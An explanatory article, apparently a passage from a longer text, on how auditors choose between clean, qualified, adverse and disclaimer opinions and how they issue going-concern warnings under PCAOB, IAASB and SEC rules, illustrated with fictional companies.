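# Qualified, Adverse and Going-Concern Opinions by Auditors Whom the Client Pays

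## What an audit is and who pays for it

An audit is an examination of a company's accounts by an outside accounting firm, the auditor. It ends in a short published opinion on whether the accounts present the company's finances fairly under the accounting rules. American law requires companies whose shares or bonds trade publicly to have an audit every year, and most other countries have similar laws. Auditing standards define a few possible opinions, from favourable to adverse, and prescribe much of the wording for each.

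A company pays the auditor that examines its accounts, so an auditor that gives an unfavorable opinion is criticizing its own customer. Auditors have a fixed scale of opinions for reporting bad news, but whether they report it may depend more on who hires them, who inspects their work and who can sue them than on the scale itself.

### What managers claim and what auditors check

Financial statements are the tables and notes in which a company accounts for its money. The balance sheet lists what the company owns and owes on a given date, the income statement shows revenue, costs and profit over a year, and other statements track cash and the shareholders' stake. Managers prepare the statements, and in each line they make at least one claim and usually several.

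The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the standards for auditors of listed companies. *AS 1105*, its standard on evidence, sorts management's claims into five kinds. If the accounts list "inventory, $4 million", managers are claiming that the goods exist, that the figure leaves nothing out, that $4 million is an appropriate value, that the company holds the rights to the goods, and that the accounts classify and describe them properly. Managers can be wrong about just one of these, since the warehouse may be full of goods that belong to a supplier.

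Some of these claims concern plain fact, while others, such as an estimate of what last season's unsold coats will sell for, are closer to judgment. *The Securities Acts and Independent Auditors* (Wiesen, 1978) quotes a 1933 memorandum to Congress in which George O. May, senior partner of the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, wrote that accounts are largely expressions of opinion, based partly on conventions and assumptions.

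The auditor tests the claims against evidence and the accounting rules. For the inventory, that might mean watching the company's staff count the goods, inspecting purchase invoices, writing to an outside warehouse for confirmation, redoing the arithmetic, and checking whether the total is plausible given the year's sales. Auditors also question managers, but the PCAOB does not accept the answers as sufficient evidence on their own. It ranks evidence from a knowledgeable outsider above evidence only from the company's files.

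No auditor looks at everything. Where an account holds a few very large items, the auditor may examine them all. Otherwise the auditor picks out items that look large, odd or risky, or draws a sample and infers from it what the rest of the account is like. Only a sample supports that inference, because hand-picked items are poor evidence about the rest. May defended selective testing in 1933, arguing that even a large staff could not examine every transaction of a moderate-sized corporation. According to Wiesen, that year's model audit report was the first to mention testing.

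An audit therefore gives "reasonable assurance", which under the PCAOB's *AS 1000* (2024) means a high level of assurance, short of certainty, that the accounts contain no error large or important enough to matter, whether from a mistake or from fraud. The PCAOB attaches no percentage to it. Auditors are not expected to be experts in spotting forged documents, but they must follow up signs that a document may not be authentic. A favourable opinion does not mean that the company is well run or that its shares are worth the price.

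Auditors have often pointed out these limits, and regulators have grown impatient with this. In *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies that sell securities to the American public, objected to auditors who begin with what they are not responsible for. It believed this attitude could make auditors less sceptical and fraud harder to catch.

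### Who pays and who relies

Managers prepare the accounts and stay responsible for them after the audit. The company pays the auditor. The auditor addresses its report to the shareholders and the board of directors, but the PCAOB also counts people who might buy the shares later, bondholders, banks and other creditors as users of the accounts. Most of these users have no contract with the auditor and will never pay it. The PCAOB nonetheless puts the auditor's duty to protect investors above its relationship with management.

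The customer and the beneficiary of an audit are therefore different people. A house buyer who hires a surveyor wants to know about any damp, whereas managers who hire an auditor usually hope for a clean opinion, and their pay or jobs may depend on it.

There are still practical reasons for the company to pay for its audit. An audit benefits every shareholder and lender, so each would rather let the others pay, and someone with a hundred shares cannot get into the company's warehouse. The company can spread the cost over all its owners and open its books. These reasons explain why the company should pay, but not why it should also choose the auditor. Explaining that requires looking at how the American rules came about.

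### The choice Congress made in 1933

American companies were paying auditors before any federal securities law required them to. From April 1932, the New York Stock Exchange asked every company applying for a listing to promise audited annual accounts. A year later, Colonel Arthur Carter, managing partner of the accounting firm Haskins & Sells and president of New York's society of certified public accountants, told a Senate committee that 85 percent of the companies on the exchange already had independent audits.

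The committee was considering what became the Securities Act of 1933, the law that governs the sale of new shares and bonds. Wiesen reads the bill as requiring government auditors to go into the companies that issued these securities. Fritz (2012), in a history for the SEC Historical Society, writes that the early drafts called for an audit only where a company's filed statements looked doubtful. Both agree that the committee considered using government auditors and that Carter did much to turn it towards private ones.

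Carter's case was mostly about competence and cost. He argued that accountants who had audited a company for twenty years knew its books and its pitfalls, and could do the work faster and more cheaply than government officials. When Senator Reynolds suggested that the government might hire five or six hundred accountants, Carter doubted that they would leave their practices and added that Washington would need more buildings to house them.

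Independence came up only in passing at the hearing. Carter explained that public accountants audit a company's controller, the officer in charge of its books, and Senator Barkley asked who audits the accountants. "Our conscience," Carter replied. He added that the controller could not do the job himself because the company employed him and he took orders from his superiors. An auditor who depends on the company's fees might seem to have a milder form of the same problem, but no one at the hearing pursued the point. Later Reynolds asked, "Who pays you?" Carter answered that an audit did not cost $75 a day, and the conversation turned to daily rates, which he put at about $25 on average.

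Under the government plan, companies would still have paid for audits, but no longer directly to auditors they chose. Congress meant to fund the official audits from the fees that companies paid to register their securities.

Congress adopted a commercial arrangement that most large companies already had, and barely discussed who paid. The SEC claimed in 1958 that the committee had considered the options "at length", and Fritz uses the same words, but Wiesen, who went through the hearings for a commission on auditors' responsibilities, found little sign of it. The transcript supports Wiesen. Carter had to give the 85 percent figure twice, and the chairman hurried him along after fewer than eight pages of testimony, just as the discussion reached the purpose of an independent audit. When Robert Healy, chief counsel of the Federal Trade Commission, told senators in 1934 that he hoped accountants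 would one day hold federal licences and report to shareholders instead of directors, the chairman answered that the committee already had enough to deal with.

The 1933 act required independent accountants to certify the accounts in new offerings. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the SEC and let it require the same for listed companies' annual reports.

Congress did add a counterweight in section 11 of the 1933 act, which let investors sue an accountant who had certified false or misleading accounts in an offering. The accountant could defend himself by showing that he had made a reasonable investigation. Negligence was enough for liability, without proof of fraud. William O. Douglas, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote at the time with a co-author that the law measured the accountant's duty by his service to investors rather than his relation to his employer. Wiesen suggests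 that Congress may have expected the threat of lawsuits to help auditors stand up to their clients, but he infers this from the statute, having found little direct evidence of what members had in mind.

### Who writes the standards

In the early 1930s the accounting profession and the New York Stock Exchange together worked out the standard form of audit report. Today, who sets auditing standards depends on the company. For US listed companies it is the PCAOB, which Congress created in 2002. The SEC appoints the PCAOB's five board members and approves its budget and any change to its standards, as Ho explains in *SEC Chairman Atkins Expects New PCAOB Members to Bring Board*. In January 2026 the SEC replaced most of the board at once, naming four new members.

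Auditors of other American companies follow the standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's own association. Most other countries use the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), sometimes with local changes. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the ISAs, and a separate Public Interest Oversight Board oversees its work, according to the IAASB's *ISA 805 (Revised), Special Considerations* (2016).

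### A confidential job with a public result

Auditors read contracts, legal correspondence and forecasts that a company would never publish. Professional ethics rules require them to keep these confidential, and managers would otherwise have good reason to show them less. The duty also covers much of what auditors write. The IAASB advises that an auditor may need the board's consent before sharing letters written to the board with anyone else, unless the law requires disclosure. Some countries legally require auditors to report certain matters to a regulator.

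The company includes the auditor's opinion in its own public filing. The SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017), a guide by the agency's staff, calls for a dated and signed audit report that clearly states the scope of the audit and the auditor's opinion.

The client has no right to edit the auditor's opinion. The PCAOB's *AS 3101* prescribes the title of a favourable report, its addressees, and the headings and contents of its opening sections, and it includes a model text. The accounting firm signs the report. The IAASB requires an auditor who plans to give an unfavourable opinion to tell the board the reasons and wording beforehand. Directors can then dispute the facts or produce more evidence, but the auditor makes the final decision.

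The company can change the accounts. If managers correct the inventory figure, the auditor drops the objection and the public may never learn of it. Listed companies in the United States have a strong reason to resolve objections this way, because SEC staff will, with rare exceptions, treat an annual report as deficient and late if the auditor has rejected the accounts, qualified its approval or declined to give an opinion. A favourable opinion reads the same whether the auditor and managers had no dispute, the auditor won a hard argument or the auditor lost one.

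Investors have long complained about this. In the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on the Auditor's Report* (2017), the PCAOB conceded that the report conveyed little of what auditors learn and had barely changed since the 1940s. Its reform kept the pass/fail opinion and added a section on "critical audit matters", the points that required the auditor's most difficult judgments. The PCAOB still does not expect auditors to reveal unpublished facts about the company in that section, unless they cannot otherwise explain why a matter was critical or how they dealt with it.

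### Material and pervasive

Auditors object in public only to errors that are material, which means large or important enough to affect the decisions of a reasonable reader of the accounts. The PCAOB uses the US Supreme Court's test, under which a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have seen it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. At a company with a $10 million profit, $2 million of sales that never took place is material, but a $3,000 mistake in the stationery account is not. Auditors must look at the nature of an error as well as its size, so a $50,000 error could be material if it turned a small loss into a small profit.

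A material error may also be pervasive. The AUASB, Australia's auditing standards board, defines pervasive effects as those that, in the auditor's judgment, spread beyond particular items in the accounts. Effects confined to a single item can also be pervasive if that item makes up a substantial proportion of the accounts, and so can a missing or faulty disclosure that is fundamental to understanding them. If a retailer overstates the stock in one of its many warehouses, the error may well be material, but a reader who knows about it can allow for it and use the rest of the figures. If a parent company leaves its largest subsidiary out of the accounts, sales, debts, cash and profit are all wrong, and a reader can't fix them with a single correction, so the auditor's opinion has to be harsher.

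## The four audit opinions and how an auditor chooses between them

An auditor can give one of four opinions on a company's accounts. The favourable one is the unqualified opinion, also called "clean" or "unmodified". In a qualified opinion, the auditor accepts the accounts except for one or more matters that it names. In an adverse opinion, it rejects the accounts as a whole. In a disclaimer of opinion, it declines to judge them, usually because it could not get enough evidence. Accountants call the last three modified opinions.

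Auditors of US listed companies follow the PCAOB's *AS 3105* (2017) when they depart from a clean opinion. Auditors in most other countries follow the IAASB's *ISA 705 (Revised), Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report* (2015). The two standards usually lead to the same opinion, though they treat clients that obstruct an audit a little differently.

### What is wrong, and how far it spreads

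An auditor with a material problem has to decide two things. One is whether it has found a misstatement or merely lacks the evidence to tell whether there is one. The other is whether the effects, or possible effects, are pervasive. The IAASB sets out the results in a table:

| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts contain a misstatement | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
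| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

A misstatement can be an omission or an unjustified change of accounting method, as well as a wrong amount. In the PCAOB's model reports, the auditor qualifies its opinion on a company that leaves lease debts off its balance sheet, one that changes its method of valuing inventory without justifying the new method, and one that declines to publish a cash flow statement.

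Evidence may be missing through nobody's fault, as when a fire destroys the records or the company appoints its auditor after the year-end inventory count. Managers may also refuse to hand evidence over. In either case, the IAASB does not treat the gap as a limitation on the audit if the auditor can get sufficient evidence in another way.

Pervasive gaps in the evidence lead to a disclaimer rather than an adverse opinion, because an auditor cannot declare the accounts wrong without having seen the evidence. The PCAOB also bars auditors from disclaiming an opinion because they have found material departures from the accounting rules. An auditor that knows the accounts are wrong therefore cannot spare the client by claiming not to know.

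The PCAOB provides no table and treats pervasiveness as one of several factors in judging how serious a misstatement is, along with the dollar amount and the item's importance to that business. Neither board sets a numerical threshold for "pervasive".

### One company with four different problems

Northfield Tools is a fictional manufacturer. Its draft accounts show sales of $200 million and a pre-tax profit of $20 million, or $15 million after tax at 25 percent. It has $150 million of assets, including $30 million of inventory, and $80 million of shareholders' equity.

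A common rule of thumb sets the materiality threshold at 5 percent of pre-tax profit, which is $1 million for Northfield. The SEC's *Codification of Staff Accounting Bulletins* accepts such a figure as a first step but warns that relying on it alone has no basis in accounting literature or law.

Suppose Northfield has recorded $300,000 of repair bills as new equipment. This makes its profit 1.5 percent too high, well under the threshold, and the auditor will normally give a clean opinion even if managers leave the error in. That changes if Northfield's bank can call in its loan whenever pre-tax profit falls below $19.8 million, because the correct profit is $19.7 million. According to SEC staff, a small error can be material if it hides a breach of loan terms, a missed analysts' forecast or an unlawful transaction, or if it increases a manager's bonus. Small errors also add up, so four mistakes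 of $300,000 in the same direction would overstate profit by $1.2 million.

Now suppose that Northfield values all its inventory at cost, although some of its older tools will sell for $4 million less than they cost to make. The accounting rules require a write-down, which would lower pre-tax profit to $16 million, cut tax by $1 million, and cut both net profit and equity by $3 million. The misstatement is clearly material, but it starts in one account, and a reader who has these figures can correct the rest. The auditor therefore gives a qualified opinion, as in the IAASB's model report for a similar case. If the required write-down were $22 million, Northfield would have made a loss instead of the reported profit, and the auditor might well decide that inventory was a large enough part of the financial statements to call for an adverse opinion.

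The third problem is bigger because it affects almost every line of the accounts. Northfield owns two subsidiaries with $120 million of sales and $70 million of debt but reports them only as a $25 million investment, when the rules require it to combine their figures with its own. The auditor therefore gives an adverse opinion. The auditor may not be able to supply the right numbers, and in the IAASB's model report on an omitted subsidiary, the auditor states that the effects have not been worked out.

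Finally, suppose the accounts may be correct, but managers will not let the auditor watch the inventory count. If they keep the auditor out of only one depot, which holds $3 million of goods, the worst case would reduce pre-tax profit from $20 million to $17 million, and the IAASB's table points to a qualified opinion. If they keep the auditor out of every warehouse, the auditor cannot rule out a $20 million shortage that would wipe out the year's profit, and should issue a disclaimer.

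The PCAOB is stricter about the single depot. Under its rules, an auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion when the client imposes restrictions that significantly limit the audit, so Northfield's opinion would depend on whether its auditor considered the closed depot significant. A single gap can be enough for a disclaimer. In one of the IAASB's model reports, the auditor disclaims because it could not examine a joint venture that made up over 90 percent of the group's net assets.

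### Rules against softening the wording

An auditor can choose the right opinion but word it so gently that readers miss it. The SEC complained of this in 1962, when many small companies were selling shares to the public for the first time. The accounting profession had required auditors to watch inventory counts since 1939, after an investigation of McKesson & Robbins, a drug company that had reported nonexistent inventory, but an auditor new to a company had often seen only the latest count. In one report reprinted in the SEC's *Accounting Series Releases* (1968), the auditor wrote that it had "no reason to believe" earlier inventories were misstated, then gave its opinion "with the foregoing comment regarding inventories". The SEC sometimes could not tell whether auditors who wrote like this meant to limit their opinions at all.

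Today a qualified opinion must include the word "except" or "exception", usually in the phrase "except for". The PCAOB forbids "subject to" and "with the foregoing explanation" because they are "not clear or forceful enough", and the IAASB rejects both for the same reason. The PCAOB also forbids auditors to call accounts fair "when read in conjunction with Note 1", because the notes are already part of the accounts and readers are likely to misunderstand the phrase.

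When evidence is missing, the exception must concern the company's figures, not the auditor's work. Northfield's auditor would have to write that the accounts are fair except for any adjustments that might have been necessary if it had been able to examine the inventory. It could not write "except for the limitation on the scope of our audit", which might sound like a gap in paperwork. It also could not leave Northfield to explain the gap in a note, because describing the audit is the auditor's responsibility.

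The IAASB requires the opinion section to be headed "Qualified Opinion", "Adverse Opinion" or "Disclaimer of Opinion", so a reader leafing through an annual report can spot a problem from the heading alone. The PCAOB requires a special heading only for disclaimers. Its model adverse report is headed "Opinion on the Financial Statements", and the reader has to reach the words "do not present fairly" to learn that the auditor has rejected the accounts.

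Under the PCAOB's standard, an auditor who gives a qualified or adverse opinion must also use the next paragraph to give all the substantive reasons for it and the main effects of the problem on the company's finances, or state that it cannot reasonably determine those effects. For Northfield's old tools, that means disclosing the $4 million write-down and its effect on profit. The auditor must also disclose a second serious problem, even if the first was enough to justify an adverse opinion.

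If managers leave out a required disclosure, the auditor should generally include the missing information in its own report. The IAASB excuses the auditor, however, if managers have not prepared the information, if the auditor cannot readily obtain it for some other reason, or if it would be too long for the report. Managers may therefore be able to keep an embarrassing figure out of the report by never compiling it, although the auditor will still disclose the omission.

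The PCAOB and the IAASB both forbid an auditor who gives an adverse opinion or a disclaimer from adding a favourable opinion on a single item, such as the cash balance. The PCAOB is concerned that such opinions "tend to overshadow or contradict" the main conclusion. Auditors may still give different opinions on different years. The IAASB also lets an auditor approve the closing balance sheet while disclaiming an opinion on the year's profit. This suits an auditor who arrived too late for the opening inventory count, because an error in opening inventory distorts the year's costs but need not affect what the company owns at the end of the year.

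The rules on disclaimers are the strictest. Even if the auditor has spent months testing Northfield's sales, wages and bank balances, the PCAOB does not let it list those procedures, because the list might make readers forget that there is no opinion. Under the IAASB's standard, the auditor writes that it "was engaged to audit" the accounts, not that it has audited them. It must also normally leave out the section on key audit matters, the international counterpart of the PCAOB's critical audit matters, because discussing how it handled difficult areas could make the accounts look more credible than they are.

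All of this applies only after an auditor has decided that a problem is material. An auditor that wants to please Northfield does not need soft phrases if it can persuade itself that the old tools will sell.

### How "subject to" disappeared

Auditors in the United States used to issue "subject to" opinions, a standard form of qualified opinion, when a company faced a large uncertainty. In February 1975, the accounting firm Peat, Marwick, Mitchell & Co. approved the accounts of Armstrong Cork, a flooring manufacturer, "subject to" the outcome of a patent lawsuit whose cost nobody could yet estimate. According to the article *Uncertainty and the subject-to qualification*, accountants originally used the phrase for unfair presentation as well as uncertainty, but later only for uncertainty about future events.

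This left readers to guess whether the auditor had found a fault in the accounts or was pointing to a risk the company had already described properly. An auditor is also no better than anyone else at predicting a court's decision. In the late 1970s, the AICPA's commission on auditors' responsibilities, for which Wiesen had studied the 1933 hearings, recommended abolishing the "subject to" opinion, and the committee that wrote the AICPA's auditing standards agreed. Both argued that it gave readers no useful information.

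Some of those readers disagreed. Shank, Dillard and Bylinski (1979), in *What Do "Subject To" Auditors' Opinions Mean to Investors?*, asked chartered financial analysts about eight real cases involving lawsuits or assets of doubtful value. Most of the analysts' answers favoured a qualified opinion or a disclaimer. That is good evidence that professional investors wanted a warning from the auditor, but weaker evidence that they learned anything from it beyond what was already in the notes.

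A 1982 draft standard would have ended the "subject to" opinion, but the opinion survived until 1988. In April of that year, the AICPA issued nine standards on what AICPA (1993) calls the expectation gap, the difference between what the public and auditors think auditors are responsible for. One of them, described in the AICPA's *Statements on Auditing Standards* (1988), abolished the "subject to" opinion. Auditors would instead discuss a material uncertainty in an explanatory paragraph after the opinion, which could stay clean. The rules applied from January 1, 1989, according to the PCAOB's archived text, *Reports on Audited Financial Statements*. The AICPA later dropped the general requirement for a paragraph on uncertainties in an amendment published in its *Statements on Auditing Standards* (1995). Auditors must still add a paragraph if they have substantial doubt that a company can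 stay in business.

Under the PCAOB's current standard, a company in Armstrong Cork's position would ordinarily get a clean opinion if it described the lawsuit adequately and the evidence supported its account. Playing down the danger would be a misstatement. If managers withheld evidence about the case, the auditor would face a scope limitation, which is an obstacle to getting the evidence it needs. Uncertainty about the outcome is no longer enough by itself to justify a qualified opinion, so differences in the number of qualified opinions before and after 1989 partly reflect a change in how auditors label such cases.

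The change might have made auditors more willing to mention uncertainties, since a paragraph under a clean opinion upsets a client less than a qualification. In *SAS 58, Audit Firm Size, And The Incidence Of Uncertainties*, Griner, Dugan and Klersey found that small audit firms mentioned uncertainties more often after the change, while large firms did not. Perhaps small firms had been more afraid of losing a client. But the AICPA changed several other duties at the same time, so comparing reports from before and after cannot show that the softer format was the cause.

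### When managers withhold evidence

An auditor may discover halfway through the work that managers are blocking something it needs. The IAASB sets out what to do next.

The auditor first asks Northfield's managers for access to the warehouses. If they still refuse, the auditor raises the matter with the board of directors, unless all the directors are also managers. The auditor also looks for other evidence, perhaps by tracing later sales of the goods or writing to an outside firm that stores some of them. The refusal may be a reason to reconsider the risk of fraud and whether to keep working for the client.

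If other evidence is sufficient, the auditor can still give a clean opinion. If it isn't, and the possible errors are material but not pervasive, the auditor qualifies the opinion. If the errors could be pervasive, the IAASB considers a qualification too weak and requires the auditor to withdraw from the audit where that is practicable and the law allows it. If the auditor can't withdraw, it disclaims an opinion.

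An auditor cannot always withdraw. Some countries forbid an auditor to leave before the end of its term, and auditors of public bodies may have to finish the audit. An auditor that has nearly finished may complete what it can, publish a disclaimer explaining the obstruction, and then leave. Before withdrawing, it must tell the board about any misstatements it found that would have led to a modified opinion. It may also have a legal or professional duty to inform a regulator or the company's owners.

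The public can learn less from an auditor's withdrawal than from a disclaimer. An auditor that resigns before reporting publishes no opinion, and what it told the board may stay confidential. Any count of disclaimers will therefore miss some of the worst cases of obstruction.

### What the SEC will accept

A company whose securities trade publicly in the United States can make little use of this scale, because SEC staff treat nearly all filings as deficient if the accountant takes exception to something in the accounts. Rule 2-02 of the SEC's Regulation S-X, which FindLaw reproduces, does seem to allow qualified opinions, since it requires the accountant to state any exception clearly and, where practicable, give its effect.

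The SEC took a similar approach in 1938 to companies that wanted to explain a disputed accounting method instead of changing it. It would accept an explanation only if the method had "substantial authoritative support" and the SEC had not already taken a position against it. Williams (1980), then the SEC's chairman, quoted this release in a speech. The complaint about inventories followed in 1962. In *Accounting Series Release No. 115* (1970), the SEC seriously questioned whether some heavily qualified opinions met Rule 2-02.

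SEC staff now refuse opinions that are qualified because the auditor could not do everything that professional standards require. In their view, the audit required by law has not taken place. They also presume that accounts that break the accounting rules are misleading, however fully the company or its auditor explains the problem. They do not accept adverse opinions or disclaimers either. In rare cases the SEC will waive an objection to a qualified opinion, but the company must obtain the waiver before it files.

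A deficient annual report counts as late, so the company may lose the use of Form S-3, a short form for selling new securities quickly, and Form S-8, which it uses to issue shares to employees. Investors who hold unregistered shares may be unable to resell them under Rule 144.

If Northfield is listed, its managers can't report the $20 million profit and accept an "except for" qualification about the old tools. Unless they persuade the auditor that it is mistaken, they can either write down the inventory, report a $16 million profit and receive a clean opinion, or fail to file an acceptable annual report.

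There is a good case for the SEC's refusal to accept qualified opinions. Investors get corrected accounts, so they don't have to adjust the profit themselves using a paragraph in the auditor's report. The refusal also strengthens the auditor's position in an argument with managers. If the SEC accepted qualified opinions, some companies would probably put up with a few critical lines in order to report an extra $4 million of profit. Over time, investors might come to see such lines as normal and give them little weight.

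One argument against the SEC's rule is that it discourages auditors from issuing qualified opinions. A qualified opinion is supposed to be the mild option, for a problem that readers can allow for, but under the rule it can cut a company off from the capital markets just as an adverse opinion can. An auditor with doubts about $1.5 million of inventory may hesitate to do that to a paying client, and may find reasons to call the amount immaterial. If the auditor then issues a clean opinion, investors don't learn about the doubts that an "except for" opinion would have disclosed.

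The rule can also hurt companies that have done nothing wrong. After the American banking troubles of the 1980s, healthy companies bought failing banks, some of which had never had an audit. SEC rules generally required audited accounts for a large acquisition, and a qualified opinion or a disclaimer was not acceptable. The agency's staff acknowledged that a buyer might be unable to raise money from the public for up to three years. They therefore offered waivers where audited accounts were not reasonably available and the bank's assets were no more than 20 percent of the buyer's. They would also consider waivers for larger purchases that depended on federal help.

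The rule makes more sense for misstatements than for missing evidence. Northfield's managers can write down their inventory in an afternoon, so there is little reason to let them publish a figure their auditor knows is wrong. But nobody can go back and check what a failed bank's files contained three years ago, so a qualified opinion may be the most accurate report anyone can give. The waivers cover some of these cases, but only at the staff's discretion.

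SEC staff accept accounts with a going-concern paragraph, a warning of substantial doubt about the company's survival, if the company prominently discloses its difficulties and a workable plan for overcoming them. They also accept an adverse internal-control opinion, a finding that the company's controls over financial reporting do not work, if the opinion on the accounts themselves is clean.

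## How auditors warn that a company may not survive

A company can follow every accounting rule and still be about to run out of money. Auditors warn of this danger in a going-concern paragraph, which comes after the opinion and usually leaves it unqualified.

### Why survival affects every figure

Managers normally prepare accounts assuming that the company is a going concern. This means it will stay in business for the foreseeable future, use its assets as planned and pay its debts as they fall due.

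Harrow Instruments is a fictional maker of laboratory equipment. On December 31 it has $6 million of cash, $20 million of machinery and $6 million of half-finished instruments. It owes $8 million to its bank and $4 million to suppliers, which leaves $20 million for the shareholders. But Harrow can value the machinery at $20 million only because it expects to keep using it. The machines might fetch $5 million at auction, and the half-finished instruments $1 million as scrap. Closing the business would also cost $3 million in severance pay. Harrow would have $12 million to meet $15 million of claims, and the shareholders would get nothing.

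Until liquidation is imminent, American companies prepare their accounts on the going-concern assumption that they will stay in business, as Mosco and Crowley explain in *Heads Up — FASB issues ASU on going concern*, a guide from the accounting firm Deloitte. They must then switch to accounts that show what a sale of their assets would bring. A company that is still trading but may not last therefore reports the higher going-concern values, and readers of its accounts need to know how fragile those values are.

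### From warning signs to a paragraph

Auditors of US listed companies follow the PCAOB's *AS 2415*, which the AICPA wrote and which has applied since 1989. The auditor must decide whether there is "substantial doubt" that the company can stay in business for a reasonable period, no more than one year past the date of the accounts.

The auditor starts with the evidence from the ordinary audit. The PCAOB does not require tests designed only to find signs of failure, because it expects the rest of the work to reveal them. That work includes checking whether the company has broken the terms of its loans, reading the minutes of board meetings, and asking the company's lawyers about lawsuits.

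Warning signs include repeated losses, a missed loan payment, a strike, the loss of a main customer, and suppliers who no longer sell to the company on credit. The auditor considers them together, since some matter only in combination. For example, a company that has already defaulted on a loan may not survive the loss of a large customer, which a profitable company might easily withstand.

If the signs point to substantial doubt, the auditor asks managers what they plan to do about it. They might sell assets, borrow, cut spending or raise money from shareholders. The auditor then needs evidence for the parts of the plan that matter most. If managers want to sell a factory, the auditor considers whether anyone is likely to buy it and whether the company's loan agreements allow the sale. If the plan depends on a forecast, the auditor compares earlier forecasts with what happened and looks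 especially closely at assumptions that depart from past trends or could easily change.

If the company's plan removes the doubt about its survival, the auditor adds no warning paragraph but considers whether the notes to the accounts should still describe the problems that raised the doubt. If substantial doubt remains, the auditor puts the warning paragraph immediately after the opinion.

The opinion stays unqualified as long as the notes describe the danger adequately, because accounts that disclose a company's difficulties can still be fair. If the notes are inadequate, the accounts break the accounting rules, and the auditor may have to give a qualified or even an adverse opinion. SEC staff would accept neither, so a listed company's managers have a strong reason to rewrite the notes. The PCAOB also lets auditors disclaim an opinion when the uncertainty is great, although it considers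 the going-concern paragraph enough to inform readers.

### Required and forbidden words

The warning paragraph must contain the terms "substantial doubt" and "going concern". In the PCAOB's model text, the auditor writes that the accounts assume the company will continue, but that recurring losses and a shortage of capital raise substantial doubt that it can. The auditor refers readers to a note for details and managers' plans, and adds that the accounts include no adjustments for what might happen, so Harrow's machinery would stay on the balance sheet at $20 million.

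Auditors may not make their doubt about a company's survival conditional. The PCAOB rejects, for example, the wording "Unless the Company is able to obtain financial support, there is substantial doubt". Every company would be in doubt if it lost its funding, so this wording leaves readers to judge how likely that is. The auditor has examined management's plans and must reach its own conclusion.

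The model text is still sparse. It gives no probability of failure and no date by which the money might run out. The auditor does not have to explain why it found managers' plans unconvincing. A reader who wants to know whether Harrow has enough money for two months or ten must look in the notes, which managers write.

### Two versions of a rescue

Harrow started the year with $6 million in cash and uses $1.5 million a month, so its cash will last until the end of April. Its $8 million bank loan falls due on June 30. When the auditor finishes its work on March 1, Harrow has $3 million left. The PCAOB requires the auditor to consider the period through December 31. For the full year, Harrow needs $18 million for its operations and $8 million to repay the bank, which is $20 million more than it had at the start.

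Suppose Harrow's managers are negotiating a new $25 million loan. They have a draft agreement and say the bank is keen, but nobody has signed. The auditor can ask the bank, which may well decline to put anything in writing. Harrow cannot survive without the loan, and without a commitment the auditor has little evidence that the money will arrive, so the auditor should normally conclude that substantial doubt remains. If the notes explain the April shortage and the unsigned loan, Harrow gets a clean opinion with a going-concern paragraph.

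Now suppose the bank signed a committed credit line of $25 million before March 1. The auditor reads the contract to check that the bank cannot refuse to lend if, say, Harrow's sales fall below a certain level. Harrow now has $31 million to cover $26 million of needs, which leaves $5 million at the end of the year. The auditor must also test the forecast. If managers predicted spending of $1.1 million a month last year and spent $1.5 million, a similar overrun would bring this year's monthly spending to about $2 million. Harrow would then need $32 million and run out of money before December 31. If the auditor finds the forecast reliable, the auditor can leave the paragraph out.

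The bank might instead sign in May, after Harrow has published its accounts. Harrow could then ask the auditor to reissue its report without the paragraph. Under the PCAOB's *AI 15*, an official interpretation of the standard, the auditor can refuse. Before reissuing the report, it must audit the new loan, check what else has happened since the original report, and reassess Harrow's prospects.

The outcome in these cases depends on the signature because an auditor can verify it. Many rescue plans contain nothing as definite. When a plan depends on cutting costs or winning back customers, an auditor that wants to keep its client has more room to accept managers' assurances. The rules on wording apply only after the auditor has decided that the doubt is substantial.

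### How much doubt is substantial

The PCAOB warns readers not to treat the absence of a going-concern paragraph as assurance that a company will survive. It adds that if a company fails within a year of a report without the paragraph, this does not in itself show that the auditor did poor work. An auditor can judge only what is known by the date of its report, and Harrow's factory might burn down or its bank might collapse after that date.

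The warning protects auditors from blame, but it is also justified because a company can be in serious danger and still fall below the threshold for a going-concern paragraph. The PCAOB has never defined "substantial doubt". Mosco and Crowley cite an academic study that put the threshold auditors use at between 50 and 70 percent. If that is right, a company with a 40 percent chance of failing would get no paragraph.

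Managers apply a different test. Since 2016, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes American accounting rules, has required them to assess whether their company can survive. Under its rules, substantial doubt exists when it is "probable" that the company will be unable to pay its debts due within a year of issuing the accounts. Some commenters on the FASB's proposal took "probable" to mean more than 70 percent.

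The FASB's rule is stricter about rescue plans. According to the Center for Audit Quality's *Going Concern* (2020), a guide from an American association of audit firms, managers must first make the assessment without counting any plan they have not fully carried out. They may then count a plan only if they approved it before issuing the accounts and it will probably be carried out and probably work. Even if the plan removes the doubt, they must still disclose the problem. Harrow's managers could count the credit line from the start, because the bank signed it before they issued the accounts. If they were relying instead on an approved but uncompleted sale of new shares, they would have to describe the cash shortage even if the sale was likely to solve it.

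When the FASB adopted its rule, PCAOB staff told auditors to keep making their own evaluation. The magazine CFO reported that, according to the staff, an auditor might still need to add a paragraph even if managers did not have to disclose anything. Ho, in *Auditing and Accounting Boards Should Work Together*, reports that PCAOB staff examined accounts for 2016 and found that in 13 percent of cases the auditor reported substantial doubt but managers did not. Auditors may have been more candid than managers in these cases, but their lower threshold for reporting doubt could also explain the difference.

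### The new international standard

Companies audited under international standards will soon get a fuller report. The IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 570 (Revised 2024), Going Concern* (2025) applies to accounting periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026, so most companies will first see it in the audit of their 2027 accounts. All 18 board members voted for the revision, which the IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2025) attributes partly to corporate failures that led to demands for more openness from companies and auditors.

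Every report must now discuss going concern, unless the auditor disclaims an opinion or rejects the going-concern assumption. If the auditor has found no serious threat, it writes under the heading "Going Concern" that managers were right to use the assumption and that it has identified no "material uncertainty" (the IAASB's counterpart to substantial doubt) about the company's survival. The auditor must add that its conclusion is not a guarantee.

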